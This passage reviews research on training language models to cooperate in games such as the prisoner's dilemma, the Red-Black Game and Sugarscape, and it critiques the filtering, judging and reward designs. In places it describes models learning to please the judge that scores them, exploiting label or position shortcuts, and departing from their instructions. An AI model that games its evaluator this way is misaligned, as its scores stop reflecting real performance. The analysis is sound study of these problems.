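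Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, had models role-play social situations, such as persuading a friend to join a trip, in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how well each character achieved its goal, and the researchers kept the highly rated dialogues. They trained Mistral-7B first on GPT-4's dialogues and then on dialogues it generated itself.

On the 14 hardest tasks, GPT-4 scored the trained model almost as high as its own play (5.71 against 5.89), but human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 had provided the example play, selected the training data and scored the results, so the small model had probably learned to produce what GPT-4 rates highly as well as what works. The scores also measure how well a player achieves a private goal, which is closer to the player's own payoff than to cooperation, although human raters did find the trained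 model better at maintaining relationships than the original Mistral.

By 2026, filtering recorded attempts had become routine for AI agents. In *Marathoner* (2026), the Kimi K3 model attempted about 53,000 computer tasks using three different sets of agent software. The researchers kept 40,820 attempts that passed every automatic test and used them to train a much smaller model. Filtering suits computer tasks because a program either passes its tests or fails them. A social dilemma has no equivalent test for good play, so the trainer has to choose what counts as success. Other researchers have moved from filtering to reinforcement learning, and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several self-play reinforcement learning methods designed for games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

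### Selecting for forward-looking reasons

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) selected records for the reasoning they contained, regardless of score. They had seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. Models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future and less about past defections and risks. The researchers trained a model on this reasoning to test whether it helped sustain cooperation or only accompanied it.

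They started with reasoning that six models had written during a three-player public goods game. A keyword filter removed about 28% of these traces because they contained no terms such as "future", "long-term" or "mutual benefit". From the rest, the researchers drew a random sample of 12,000, balanced across the models and history lengths, and narrowed it down:

| Step | Traces left |
|---|---|
| Random sample after the keyword filter | 12,000 |
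| Judge model gives at least 9 for forward-looking reasoning, 9 for logic and 7 for specific use of the history | 5,124 |
| More forward-looking terms than reactive ones, by a separate word count | 4,285 |
| At most three traces with the same first 50 characters | 1,843 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the judge and scored each trace from 0 to 10 on all three measures. It was also one of the seven models in the study, so it may have graded some of its own reasoning. The word count guarded against traces that the judge had scored too generously. The last step removed more than half of what was left, which shows how repetitive recorded play can be.

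Repetition can also make validation results misleading. Trainers usually set aside some examples as validation data, to test the model on text it hasn't trained on. If a validation example is nearly identical to a training example, the model can do well on it from memory. Liu and colleagues avoided this leakage by grouping traces with the same opening into families and assigning each whole family to either training or validation, which gave 1,751 training traces and 92 validation traces. With an ordinary random split, 54% of the validation traces would have shared an opening with a training trace, and the model would have appeared to learn better than it had.

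Liu and colleagues filtered the traces without considering the chosen move, to avoid the circular result of a model cooperating because it was trained on cooperative moves. Even so, 98% of the selected traces ended in cooperation, and the researchers acknowledge that their filtering reduces the problem without removing it. One could test whether the moves or the reasoning led the model to cooperate by training another model on traces with the same rate of cooperation but different reasoning.

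They then trained Mistral-7B with LoRA for three passes through the data, giving more weight to traces with higher scores for forward-looking reasoning and use of the history. These are its cooperation rates when players could see the last 80 rounds:

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (used in training) | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
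| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a price and both receive the lower one, plus a bonus for whoever named it and minus a penalty for the other. Cooperating means naming a high price. This game provides the best evidence that the model learned more than a label. The cooperative move was called A0 in both the public goods game and the trust game, so a model that had only learned to answer "A0" would look cooperative in both. In the traveler's dilemma, A0 was the lowest price and the cooperative move was A3. However, the result was also least stable in this game, where between 12% and 25% of runs still collapsed into defection at some history lengths.

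Part of the effect could come from the history, because a model that cooperates from the start is later shown a record full of cooperation. In another experiment, the team replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation. Untrained Mistral then cooperated in 45% of trust game moves and 52% of traveler's dilemma moves. Both rates are well below the trained model's, so a cooperative history can't explain all of the gain.

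In these games, every player was a copy of the same model, so a cooperation rate of 100% doesn't show whether the trained model would stop cooperating with someone who exploits it or keep cooperating unconditionally. Liu and colleagues present the training as a test of their explanation and don't recommend it as a way to make agents cooperate.

### Four games under five filters

Records can be scored by the player's own payoff, the combined payoff, the moves or the reasoning, and each choice leads to very different records being kept. Four invented records from five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, illustrate this. C means cooperate and D means defect. The player's points are listed first, then the opponent's.

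| | Player | Opponent | Points | Player's reason in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | DDDDD | CCCCC | 20, 0 | "Mutual trust matters in the long term. They keep cooperating, so I can keep earning 4." |
| B | CDCCD | CCCCC | 17, 9 | "Neither action looks better to me, so I'll pick one at random." |
| C | CCCCC | CDDDD | 3, 19 | "This action is first in the list, so it's probably the expected answer." |
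| D | CDDCD | DDDDD | 3, 11 | "They defected again, so I won't risk another loss. If they cooperate, I will too, since we'd both get 3." |

Record D is worth keeping if the trainer wants forgiving reciprocity. The player cooperates at first, stops when the opponent exploits it, cooperates once more in round four, and has a sensible reason for stopping again.

The payoff filters below keep records that score above the average of the four records (10.75 for the player's own points and 20.5 for the combined points). The move filter keeps records in which the player cooperated in at least three rounds. The word-count filter keeps records that use "mutual", "future" and "long term" more often than "defected", "risk" and "loss". The careful judge reads the moves and the reason together.

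| | Own points | Combined points | Moves | Word count | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exploiter | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep | Drop |
| B: random player | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| C: follows the list | Drop | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| D: reciprocator | Drop | Drop | Drop | Drop | Keep |

Selecting by a player's own points would make the exploiter, who has the highest score, the first example that a model learns to copy. This filter also favors players who met a generous opponent. D could have earned at most 5 points against an opponent who always defects, so no player facing one could have passed.

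The random player has the most combined points here because the opponent cooperated in every round. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a gambling example to describe the general problem. A record can reach a good outcome by chance, and a model that imitates it learns to make a bad bet. The paper is about models trained to produce a requested score, but the argument also applies to filters. According to *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), that way of training is popular mainly where the same actions always have the same results. A payoff table involves no chance, but for a player, the opponent's moves can be as much a matter of luck as a dice roll.

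Game length can be another source of luck. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, some games last six rounds and others last twenty. Twenty rounds of mutual defection produce 40 points in total, while six rounds of mutual cooperation produce 36. A trainer should therefore compare points per round, and preferably have the model play the same opponent several times. B's 26 points would no longer stand out beside the 30 that a steady cooperator scores against the same opponent.

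*Moves.* Selecting by moves keeps both B and C, though neither player has a reason worth learning. C's reason would produce defection if the labels were swapped. *Game-TARS* (2025), which trains a video game agent, keeps a candidate reason only if the model, given that reason, predicts the recorded action. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses a finer measure, how much a reason improves the prediction of the right answer. Both checks remove reasons unrelated to the move, but C's bad reason would pass because it leads directly to its move. Running the same round with the options in reverse order would expose it.

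*Reasoning.* The word count ranks A above D when it should do the reverse, because A's player talks about trust while exploiting someone, and D's has to mention the defections to explain the reply. A judge model should do better than a list of words, but its instructions can give it the same preference. Hsing and colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded retaliatory reasoning, so their filter would probably reject D too. Before relying on a judge, a trainer could mix in a few dozen human-labelled records like A and D and count its mistakes on each kind.

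Many trainers combine filters. *InfoFlow* (2025) describes a search agent that made two attempts at each of 18,000 tasks. The researchers kept the attempts with correct answers, then used a stronger model to remove those that had succeeded by chance or contained flawed reasoning, which left about 3,450. A similar check would also remove B and C from the games above. But if the combined-points filter runs first, it will already have removed D, so no records will be left.

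Scoring single moves could save some of what whole-game filters discard. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 attempts at programming tasks, in which at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes. The method uses a critic model to mark the bad steps and trains on the others. Similarly, a trainer could keep D's offer in round four even though the whole game earned little.

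A simpler remedy is to set a quota for each type of opponent. Without quotas, filters based on combined points or cooperative moves will mostly select games with friendly opponents, and the model will see few examples of what to do when someone defects. With quotas, D is compared only with other replies to constant defection. The trainer still has to choose the best of those replies, and ranking them by combined score would again favour unconditional cooperation.

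## A complete case: one team game used to train a cooperative agent

Hsing and colleagues wanted a model that keeps cooperating whatever the other side does, and they shaped every stage of their data to that end. They also wanted it to act as a seed agent and persuade untrained teammates to cooperate. They published their prompts, their scoring rule and a sample answer, so outsiders can compare the steps and see that several are inconsistent with each other.

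### The Red-Black Game

J. William Pfeiffer and John E. Jones included the Red-Black Game in a 1969 handbook of group training exercises, and trainers still play versions of it with people. In *The Red Black Game* (2020), a handout from the training firm Training Business Pros, one team goes into the hall and each team has three minutes to vote on a colour. The stated aim is to get the most plus points possible, which leaves open whose points count.

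In the version for language models, Black means cooperate and Red means defect. The first number in each cell is Team A's payoff.

| | Team B chooses Black | Team B chooses Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A chooses Black** | 3, 3 | −6, 6 |
| **Team A chooses Red** | 6, −6 | −3, −3 |

Choosing Red earns a team 3 points more than cooperating would, whatever the other team does, and lowers the other team's score by 9. The teams play ten rounds, with payoffs multiplied by 3 in round five, by 5 in round eight and by 10 in round ten, so the whole game is worth 7 + 3 + 5 + 10 = 25 ordinary rounds. Mutual cooperation earns the two teams a total of 6 points in an ordinary round, so the highest possible joint score is 6 × 25 = 150. The last round accounts for 60 of those points (40%). A team that switches to Red in that round gains 30 extra points, more than the 21 it can earn from mutual cooperation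 in all seven ordinary rounds.

Each team has five separate agents. They rate how keen they are to speak on a scale from 0 to 3, then speak in order of keenness, each recommending a colour and giving reasons. They then all vote at once, and the majority decides. The software clears the discussion before the next round and keeps only the results.

All five members of a team share its score, so nobody gains by betraying a teammate, and the dilemma is between the teams. An agent that persuades its teammates to choose Black has convinced them to adopt a common policy, which is a different task from getting a rival to give up an advantage.

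### One table in eight settings

The training data came from five stories about climate budgets, vaccine sharing, safety research at AI labs, economic relief before an election, and a patch for shared software. The researchers kept three settings back for testing: a trade dispute (Trade War), two engineering teams sharing graphics processors (GPU Allocation), and the abstract game with no story.

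Hsing and colleagues describe the payoffs as identical in all eight stories, but the numbers differ. In the vaccine story, if one nation hoards, the other loses about 100,000 lives whether it shares or hoards. P therefore equals S, so the story isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma.

The goals in the prompts matter more. In Trade War, the advisor's main goal is the combined economic welfare of both nations, and in GPU Allocation it is the throughput of both teams. In the abstract game, the goal is "maximum total points", which could mean the total for one team or for both. Under a joint goal, Black is the better choice in every round, so a model that followed the two story prompts carefully would always cooperate. Untrained models often didn't, perhaps because the Trade War prompt also contains a lot of pressure to defect, including a warning not to be "the sucker at this table". These tests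 therefore show whether a team acts on the concern for the joint result already in its instructions, and are weaker evidence that training gives it that concern.

### Answers written to order

To choose a teacher, the researchers compared seven models on the abstract game and four of the stories. They picked Kimi-K2, a large open model, which had the highest average joint score at 127.2, just ahead of GLM-4.6V at 124.8. They say they also chose it because it was the only model without a negative score in any setting, but their figures show no negative scores for GLM-4.6V or Gemma 3 27B either. They chose to train the lowest-scoring of the seven, Qwen3-14B, which averaged 25.2 and scored −120 in the climate story.

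They then simulated 10,000 games against programmed opponents. They list ten opponent strategies, but two have the same pattern of moves. Some defect in a block of early, middle or late rounds, and one defects only in the three multiplied rounds. Only tit-for-tat reacts to what the other team does.

The researchers gave Kimi-K2, the teacher model, situations from the recorded games and asked it to write an ideal response to each. The response should analyse the state of play, respond to earlier speakers, reason about collective welfare, stay cooperative even after exploitation and persuade without threats. Every response had to end with a vote for option A, the cooperative one. It would be misleading to call these responses recorded play, because Kimi-K2 could not choose its vote.

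In the sample answer, the teams are tied at 12 points each with five rounds left. The speaker agrees with a teammate, Dr. Chen, and argues that defecting would gain 6 points but destroy trust before the tenfold round. The speaker then answers Marcus, who fears exploitation, by saying that steady cooperation makes it easier for the other team to return to mutual benefit.

The arithmetic in this sample is wrong. A tie at 12 with five rounds to go means the teams have cooperated four times and are now in round five, where payoffs are tripled. Defecting on a cooperator would earn 18 points, 9 more than cooperating. Most of the reasons also depend on future rounds, so they would not support cooperating in round ten, which has the largest stakes. The promise to Marcus is false for nearly all the opponents in the data, because their moves are either random or follow a fixed pattern.

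The quality score for each game has four parts:

- the share of rounds in which the team cooperated (weight 0.3);
- the joint score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (0.3);
- how often the rival cooperated after the team had cooperated, with a bonus when the rival switched from Red to Black (0.2);
- how often the team cooperated straight after a defection by the rival (0.2).

Against a rival that always defects, a team that always cooperates scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.65. A tit-for-tat team cooperates once, then retaliates, and scores about 0.04. The third part of the score is meant to measure influence, but if a rival is programmed to defect early and cooperate later, the team gets a bonus for a change that would have happened anyway. The researchers also removed answers with retaliatory reasoning or reasoning purely about outcomes, although the reasoning in the sample is largely about outcomes.

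Hsing and colleagues report a dataset of 300,000 examples, each with about 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of output. That is three examples for each of ten rounds in 10,000 games, the most their procedure could produce. This total would include any examples the filter rejected, so the number actually used may have been smaller. Even a tenth of the reported total would be far more than the 400 solved games of Lu and colleagues.

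Training used LoRA with rank 128, which added about 1.2 billion trainable weights to a 14-billion-weight model. It went through the data three times in batches of 16, with a learning rate (which scales each adjustment) of 0.00001. If training used all 300,000 examples, that comes to 56,250 updates.

### One trained member in a team of five

On the held-out settings, teams of five untrained Qwen3-14B agents chose Black in 24.8% of rounds. The rate rose to 62.2% with one trained member and 95.6% with five. Results on the training stories were similar, so the model had not simply memorised arguments about vaccines and sea levels. *Alignment Propagation* (Zheng, Hsing and colleagues), an earlier version of the work, reports almost the same figures.

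Because the team decides by majority vote, three trained members out of five can win every vote without persuading anyone. So only teams with one or two trained members test whether cooperation spreads within the team.

A separate experiment on team size gives a much smaller effect for one trained member. The researchers ran each combination five times. These are the percentages of rounds in which the team cooperated, with the spread between runs:

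| Trained members | Trade War, team of 5 | GPU Allocation, team of 5 | Trade War, team of 10 | GPU Allocation, team of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 ± 5 | 78 ± 5 | 40 ± 19 | 42 ± 5 |
| 1 | 36 ± 13 | 80 ± 10 | 98 ± 5 | 100 ± 0 |
| 2 | 72 ± 19 | 88 ± 5 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

Five runs of ten rounds make 50 team decisions, so the rise from 32% to 36% in Trade War amounts to two decisions. Even if untrained teams never cooperated in the abstract game, the table would put their average over the three held-out settings at about 37%, well above the headline figure of 24.8%. Either the conditions differed or chance differences between runs are large.

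In teams of ten and fifteen, by contrast, one trained member was enough for almost complete cooperation. The researchers suggest that each argument reaches more listeners in a bigger team, and that those who agree repeat it. That could be right, but the trained member of a five-agent team also reached every teammate and had little effect. Because adding five untrained agents changed the outcome so much, the result needs more than five runs before anyone relies on it.

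The trained Qwen model also influenced other companies' models. With one trained member, cooperation in teams of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 62–70% to 90–94%. In teams of Mistral Small 3.1 24B, it rose from 36% to 79% in the abstract game but only from 42% to 52% in GPU Allocation. The cooperative option is A in all seven stories, so the model could have learned just to argue for that letter. The abstract result is evidence against this, because the options in that game are Black and Red.

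Prompting a model to cooperate takes less work than training one. The researchers replaced the trained member with other models told to value everyone's welfare equally and to prefer being exploited to exploiting. Kimi-K2 with this prompt had less effect than the small model trained on its answers. With the cooperative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more effect than the trained model, though it had less with its ordinary prompt. A developer with access to a strong model might therefore get as much effect from a few sentences of instruction as from training, at least in this game.

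*SODE* (2026), an independent comparison, found that adding steadfast cooperators had a strongly positive effect in groups of reasoning models but a negative effect in groups of instruction-tuned models.

### Whether the arguments do the work

Hsing and colleagues attribute the spread to argument. They counted the untrained agents who changed their intended vote after hearing the trained ones. With one trained member, 61 votes moved from Red to Black and 28 moved from Black to Red. With four, 37 moved to Black and none to Red. Discussion among untrained agents may change votes too, but the count doesn't include teams without a trained member for comparison.

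Their main evidence is a test in which the trained members could state only their vote, without reasons:

| | One trained member | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, muted | 38% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Cooperation, speaking normally | 66% | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Joint score, muted | −31 | −13 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that persuasion drives the effect, because cooperation disappears when members are muted, even though they still vote. The results for three and four trained members don't support this. Three members who always voted Black would win every vote, muted or not. If the team chose Black only half the time, the trained members must often have voted Red. This would mean that muting changed how they voted, perhaps because a model that writes out its reasons votes more consistently with them.

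The muted figures may average both teams' choices, even though the researchers define the cooperation rate by one team's. This reading fits the scores better. If the rival always defected, as the researchers say it did in their main experiments, a team that always chose Black would produce an average of exactly 50% and a joint score of exactly 0, which matches the results for three and four trained members. For one and two trained members, the same assumption predicts joint scores of about −36 and −18, close to the reported −31 and −13. If this reading is right, the muted teams cooperated in 76% to 100% of rounds, and muting did little or no harm. The figures for normal speech must then come from a different count or a different rival, because an average over both teams can't exceed 50% when one of them never cooperates. The raw votes would show which reading is right.

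The researchers also tested whether cooperation continues after the trained members leave. Once a team was cooperating steadily, they replaced every trained member with an untrained one. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had contained one trained member, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had contained three. It barely fell in the vaccine and AI safety stories, and fell most in the abstract game and the election story.

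Hsing and colleagues call this partial internalisation of a norm, but the remaining agents were probably responding to the record of moves and scores. They could not have recalled the arguments, because the software had cleared the earlier discussions. Untrained Mistral similarly became more cooperative when Liu and colleagues showed it an invented history of cooperation. The effect is still useful to someone running such a group, since a good record may keep it cooperating for a while.

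Nothing in the method depends on the behaviour being good, and examples that argued for Red could train an agent that spreads defection.

### From voting to trading

The most surprising result comes from a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. In this version, 100 agents move around a 20-by-20 grid for 100 time steps, gathering sugar and spice. An agent that runs out of either dies. Half the agents use up sugar quickly and the other half spice, so most need to trade. Two agents that meet can talk, make offers and agree on a swap. Each then decides whether to hand over what it promised, a choice that resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

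The researchers filled one world with copies of the trained model and another with copies of the untrained one. Both populations had the same instructions, which told them to put their own welfare first and treat trust as a liability.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters ending in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |
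| Average wealth at death | 47.5 | 144.6 |

The model had seen no trading in its training, so the gap is good evidence that something general had changed. It is less clear that the change was towards cooperation. Under the instructions, an agent's success is its own sugar plus its own spice, and it should trade when that total rises. Any net gain in units for one agent is a loss for the other, so two agents that followed this rule exactly would never agree to a trade. The trained agents did far better partly because they departed from a bad instruction, and the same tendency could be unwelcome when the instruction is good.

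Even a selfish agent has reason to trade in this game, because it is likely to starve if it refuses. So the number of broken promises would measure cooperation better than the number of completed trades. The comparison also seems to rest on one population of each kind. A hundred agents who trade with each other are not a hundred independent tests, because a few early refusals can affect all of them.

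Each agent also has a moral outlook score, from −1 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism, which it adjusts after each encounter. Both populations started at −0.8. The trained population's score rose by 0.046 and the untrained population's by 0.002. The researchers interpret this as the agents' disposition reshaping their beliefs, but the trained agents still rate themselves at about −0.75, close to pure self-interest, even though they trade with nearly everyone they meet.

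In that comparison, every agent in the successful population had been trained. To test whether cooperation would spread, Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents into a population of untrained ones with neutral instructions. Untrained agents completed 34.8% of trades with each other when no trained agents were present, 34.5% when 20% of the population was trained, 30.2% at 40%, and 38.2% at 50%. Trained and untrained agents completed 76% to 83% of their trades with each other at every proportion tested, so the trained agents were good partners but had little effect on how untrained agents treated each other. The trained agents also had altruistic instructions, which makes it hard to say how much of their success came from training.

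The strongest sign of cooperation spreading to untrained agents appears late in the simulation. Between steps 61 and 80, untrained agents completed 55.3% of trades with each other when half the population was trained, compared with 17.9% when none was. The researchers explain that an agent needs enough good encounters before early refusals make it pessimistic, and that meetings in pairs provide these more slowly than a group discussion does. Deaths could also account for some of the rise, because many untrained agents starve and those still alive after step 60 may be the ones that were willing to trade from the start.

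### When the other team defects

Hsing and colleagues chose to improve collective welfare, which doesn't show whether a cooperative team is being exploited. If one team always chooses Black and the other always chooses Red, their joint score is 0, which is better than the −150 they would get if both always chose Red. But the first team ends with −150 points and the second with 150, whereas each would have had −75 if both had always chosen Red. If the rival in the main experiments did always defect, the teams that cooperated 95.6% of the time were losing nearly as many points as they could.

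The opponent that defects only in rounds five, eight and ten is a harder case. It looks cooperative for most of the game and takes advantage when the stakes are highest. These are the final scores for three ways of playing against it:

| Response | Team | Opponent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −87 | 129 | 42 |
| Tit-for-tat | −81 | 111 | 30 |
| Cooperate until the first defection, then always defect | −33 | −33 | −66 |

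Tit-for-tat barely helps, because it punishes in rounds six and nine, when little is at stake, and is cooperating again by the next large round. Permanent retaliation protects the team but produces by far the worst joint score. A better answer might be to cooperate in the ordinary rounds and refuse in round eight, explaining that the other team betrayed them the last time the stakes were large. Such an example would teach a model to notice when it is being exploited. But Kimi-K2 was instructed to end every answer with a cooperative vote, so it could not have written this one, and the filter would have removed it as retaliation.

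## Rewarding each move by a moral rule

A trainer can also let the model play and have a program score each move by a written rule, which requires no example answers. Tennant and colleagues did this with Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion weights. They call the scores intrinsic rewards because the scores come from a moral rule chosen in advance rather than from the game's own points. *MoralReason* (2025) applies a similar idea to reasoning about written moral dilemmas.

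### How a score changes the model

Tennant and colleagues use an algorithm called PPO. An added part of the network predicts each answer's score, and answers that beat the prediction become more likely. PPO also limits how much one update can change the model. With the usual limit of 20%, if a move starts with a probability of 0.5, there is no added benefit to raising it above 0.6 in a single update.

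The penalty for drifting from the original model is subtracted from the score. It equals a weight times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. If the weight is 0.2, one of two starting values that Tennant and colleagues tried, and the model goes from cooperating half the time to 99% of the time, each cooperative answer loses 0.2 × ln(0.99/0.5), or about 0.14 points. If the original model cooperated only 1% of the time and the trained model still reached 99%, each would lose about 0.92 points.

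Each episode starts from a random pair of previous moves. The model then plays five rounds against tit-for-tat, and PPO updates it on those five moves.

### Four rules for the same move

Tennant and colleagues compared four rules. The first rewards the model with the points it scores in the game. The second takes away 3 points if the model defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and gives 0 otherwise. They call this rule deontological because it is based on a norm of conduct. The third, the utilitarian rule, gives the sum of both players' points. The fourth combines the first rule's reward with the second rule's penalty.

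The table uses payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 for every combination. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies if the opponent cooperates in the current round and the second if it defects.

| Opponent's last move | Model's move now | Own points | Norm penalty | Both players' points | Own points and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperate | 3 or 0 | 0 | 6 or 4 | 3 or 0 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 4 or 1 | −3 | 4 or 2 | 1 or −2 |
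| Defected | Cooperate | 3 or 0 | 0 | 6 or 4 | 3 or 0 |
| Defected | Defect | 4 or 1 | 0 | 4 or 2 | 4 or 1 |
| Either | Any other answer | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Defecting always scores 1 point more than cooperating under the first rule, but cooperating always scores 2 points more under the utilitarian rule. This holds even against an opponent who never cooperates, so the utilitarian rule trains the model to always cooperate.

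The norm penalty favours one move over the other only after the opponent cooperates, when cooperating scores 3 points more than defecting. After the opponent defects, both moves score 0, so tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and tossing a coin after every defection all get a perfect score. In that case the drift penalty may have the most influence, and it favours whatever the original model did.

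The combined rule is the only one of the four that scores tit-for-tat above every other strategy. Defecting always gains 1 point, but it incurs a penalty of 3 if the other player cooperated on the previous move. The rule favors tit-for-tat only while the penalty is larger than the gain from defecting. If a trainer multiplied the payoffs by ten and left the penalty at 3, the combined rule would train a model to defect every time.

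The rules also need different information. The utilitarian rule requires both players' points, which a program may not be able to observe outside a game, while the norm penalty requires only a record of the other player's last move.

Any answer that isn't permitted scores −6, which is lower than the score for any permitted answer, so a model can't gain by avoiding the choice. Tennant and colleagues could have used software to block these answers, but they worried that it might hide unwanted behaviour. However, scoring can't strengthen an answer that the model never gives, and in about one in six early runs, the model never gave a permitted answer. The researchers left those runs out of their analysis.

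### Does a move get credit for later rounds?

Against a tit-for-tat opponent, steady cooperation is worth more than defecting once the next round counts for more than a third as much as the present one. If the update gave later points that much weight, a model rewarded for its own points should learn to cooperate.

Tennant and colleagues don't state a discount factor or say whether a move gets credit for points earned in later rounds. They left most settings at the defaults of TRL, a software library for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. PPO for language models usually treats each prompt and its answer as a separate episode. Each round has its own prompt, so points from the next round would not count towards the earlier move.

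Their results suggest that this happened. When trained on its own points, the model learned to defect nearly 100% of the time. If the model cooperated in the round before an episode, five cooperative moves earn it 15 points and five defections earn it 8. An update that credited the whole episode would have strongly favoured cooperation, although a model that rarely tried cooperating twice in a row might still not have learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues describe constant defection as a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but it is a best reply to tit-for-tat only if each round counts for at most a third as much as the one before it.

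The utilitarian rule has the same short horizon. Its formula adds up only one round's points, although Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) describe it in a talk on the work as maximising a long-term outcome in society. The short horizon does no harm in their prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating raises the total in every round, but in a fishing game with a shared stock the rule would reward the group for emptying the lake.

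Crediting each move with the model's own points from later rounds would not be enough to teach reciprocity. A patient player should cooperate with tit-for-tat after every history, so an unconditional cooperator would earn as much as a reciprocator. The model would also need to play opponents that never return cooperation and see more history in the prompt, which shows only the previous round. If the model cooperated in that round and the other player defected, it can't tell whether the opponent always defects or is a tit-for-tat player answering an earlier defection.

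### What the models learned

With the utilitarian rule, the model learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but more slowly than with the norm penalty. The norm penalty soon led it to stop defecting against cooperators almost entirely. The model also came to prefer cooperation in general, although the penalty gave it no incentive to do so. One possible cause is that a model that cooperates with tit-for-tat soon sees only cooperation in return. It then trains on few prompts where the opponent has defected, and its growing preference for "action1" could spread to those prompts too.

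In later tests with a random opponent and new names for the moves, the models trained on the norm penalty mostly defected after the opponent defected. These two findings differ on how the models respond to a defection, which is the one case the rule doesn't cover. A trainer who wants a particular response should reward it in the score.

Under the combined rule, the model cooperated about half the time against tit-for-tat and learned to avoid defecting against a cooperator. It may have learned tit-for-tat itself. Two tit-for-tat players who start with the same move keep repeating it, and two who start with different moves take turns defecting. If all four pairs of opening moves are equally likely, each player therefore cooperates half the time on average.

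But the average would also be about half if some of the five runs ended in steady cooperation and others in steady defection. The later tests make it less likely that the models learned pure tit-for-tat. Against a random opponent, the combined-rule models broke the norm more often than those trained on the penalty alone, whereas a tit-for-tat player would never break it.

When two models learned at the same time by playing each other, the results under own points and under the norm penalty were similar to those against tit-for-tat. The other two rules produced slightly more defection.

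Tennant and colleagues also tried to retrain selfish models. They spent 500 episodes rewarding the models for their own points, then switched to the norm penalty or the utilitarian rule for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not as high as in models trained on one of those rules for all 1,000 episodes. In the later tests, the retrained models played similarly to the ones that had never been selfish.

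The random starts probably mattered for retraining with the norm penalty. A model that always defects against tit-for-tat can incur the penalty only in the first two rounds of an episode, before the opponent starts copying its defections, which averages one penalty in five moves. If the game had continued from one episode to the next, a model that never cooperated would have faced only defection and never incurred the penalty.

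### Four more games

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the rules carried over by giving the trained models four other games in the same format, against an opponent that moved at random. The games were stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and defective coordination. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. In defective coordination, both players do best by choosing the move labelled as defection.

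The first three columns of numbers below give the two players' combined points. The fourth gives the average total if the model always cooperates and the opponent is equally likely to make either move. The last shows how far that average is below the highest possible total.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the model always cooperates | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
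| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 17% |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 31% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 88% |

Tennant and colleagues measured a similar shortfall, which they call moral regret. The trained models did better on the utilitarian measure in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in the other three games. A player that always cooperated regardless of the payoffs would produce the same pattern, so the good result in chicken is weak evidence that the models based their moves on the total payoff.

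Defective coordination is a much better test, because the move labelled as cooperation lowers the expected total. The utilitarian model failed it, cooperating almost every time in all five games, whatever the payoffs or the opponent's last move. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it learned a bias towards cooperating because cooperation was always the right move in training. Adding a game like this one to training would penalise that bias.

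In all five games, the models trained on the norm penalty almost always kept to the norm. Tennant and colleagues count this as successful generalisation, and judged by the norm alone, it is. But in defective coordination, two players who keep to the norm after both cooperating once will earn 1 point each in every later round, when they could earn 4. This happens because the norm refers to a move labelled "cooperate", and in this game the move with that label doesn't help anyone.

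### Names and positions

A habit of choosing a particular label could explain some of these results. In the main tests, cooperation was called "action3" and defection "action4". The models behaved much as they had with the original names, so they had not simply learned to write "action1". However, cooperation still had the lower number and the top row of the table.

Tennant and colleagues then restored the original names but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" meant cooperate and came first in the table. The model trained on its own points now appeared very moral because it kept choosing "action2", while the models trained on moral rules appeared worse. The models had apparently learned to choose particular names. A model that worked from the payoffs would have switched names, and so would one that always chose the same row, since defection was still in the bottom row.

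This test is also evidence against another simple explanation for the norm-trained models' behavior, that they just repeat the name of the opponent's last move. A model that did this would follow the norm under any labels, so reversing the labels would not have made it look worse.

In another test, the researchers kept the new names and rearranged the payoff table. Swapping only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When they swapped both, the models trained on their own points chose cooperation, now in the bottom row, as often as they had chosen defection before. These models looked more cooperative than the ones trained on moral rules. "Action4" still had the higher number, so a preference for higher numbers can't explain the change. Without familiar names, the models seem to have relied partly on position.

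The researchers randomised the order of the two moves in the sentences, but the main training always used the same table layout. Each name also kept one meaning throughout a training run. Mixing both meanings and all four layouts in the same run would have made these shortcuts much less useful.

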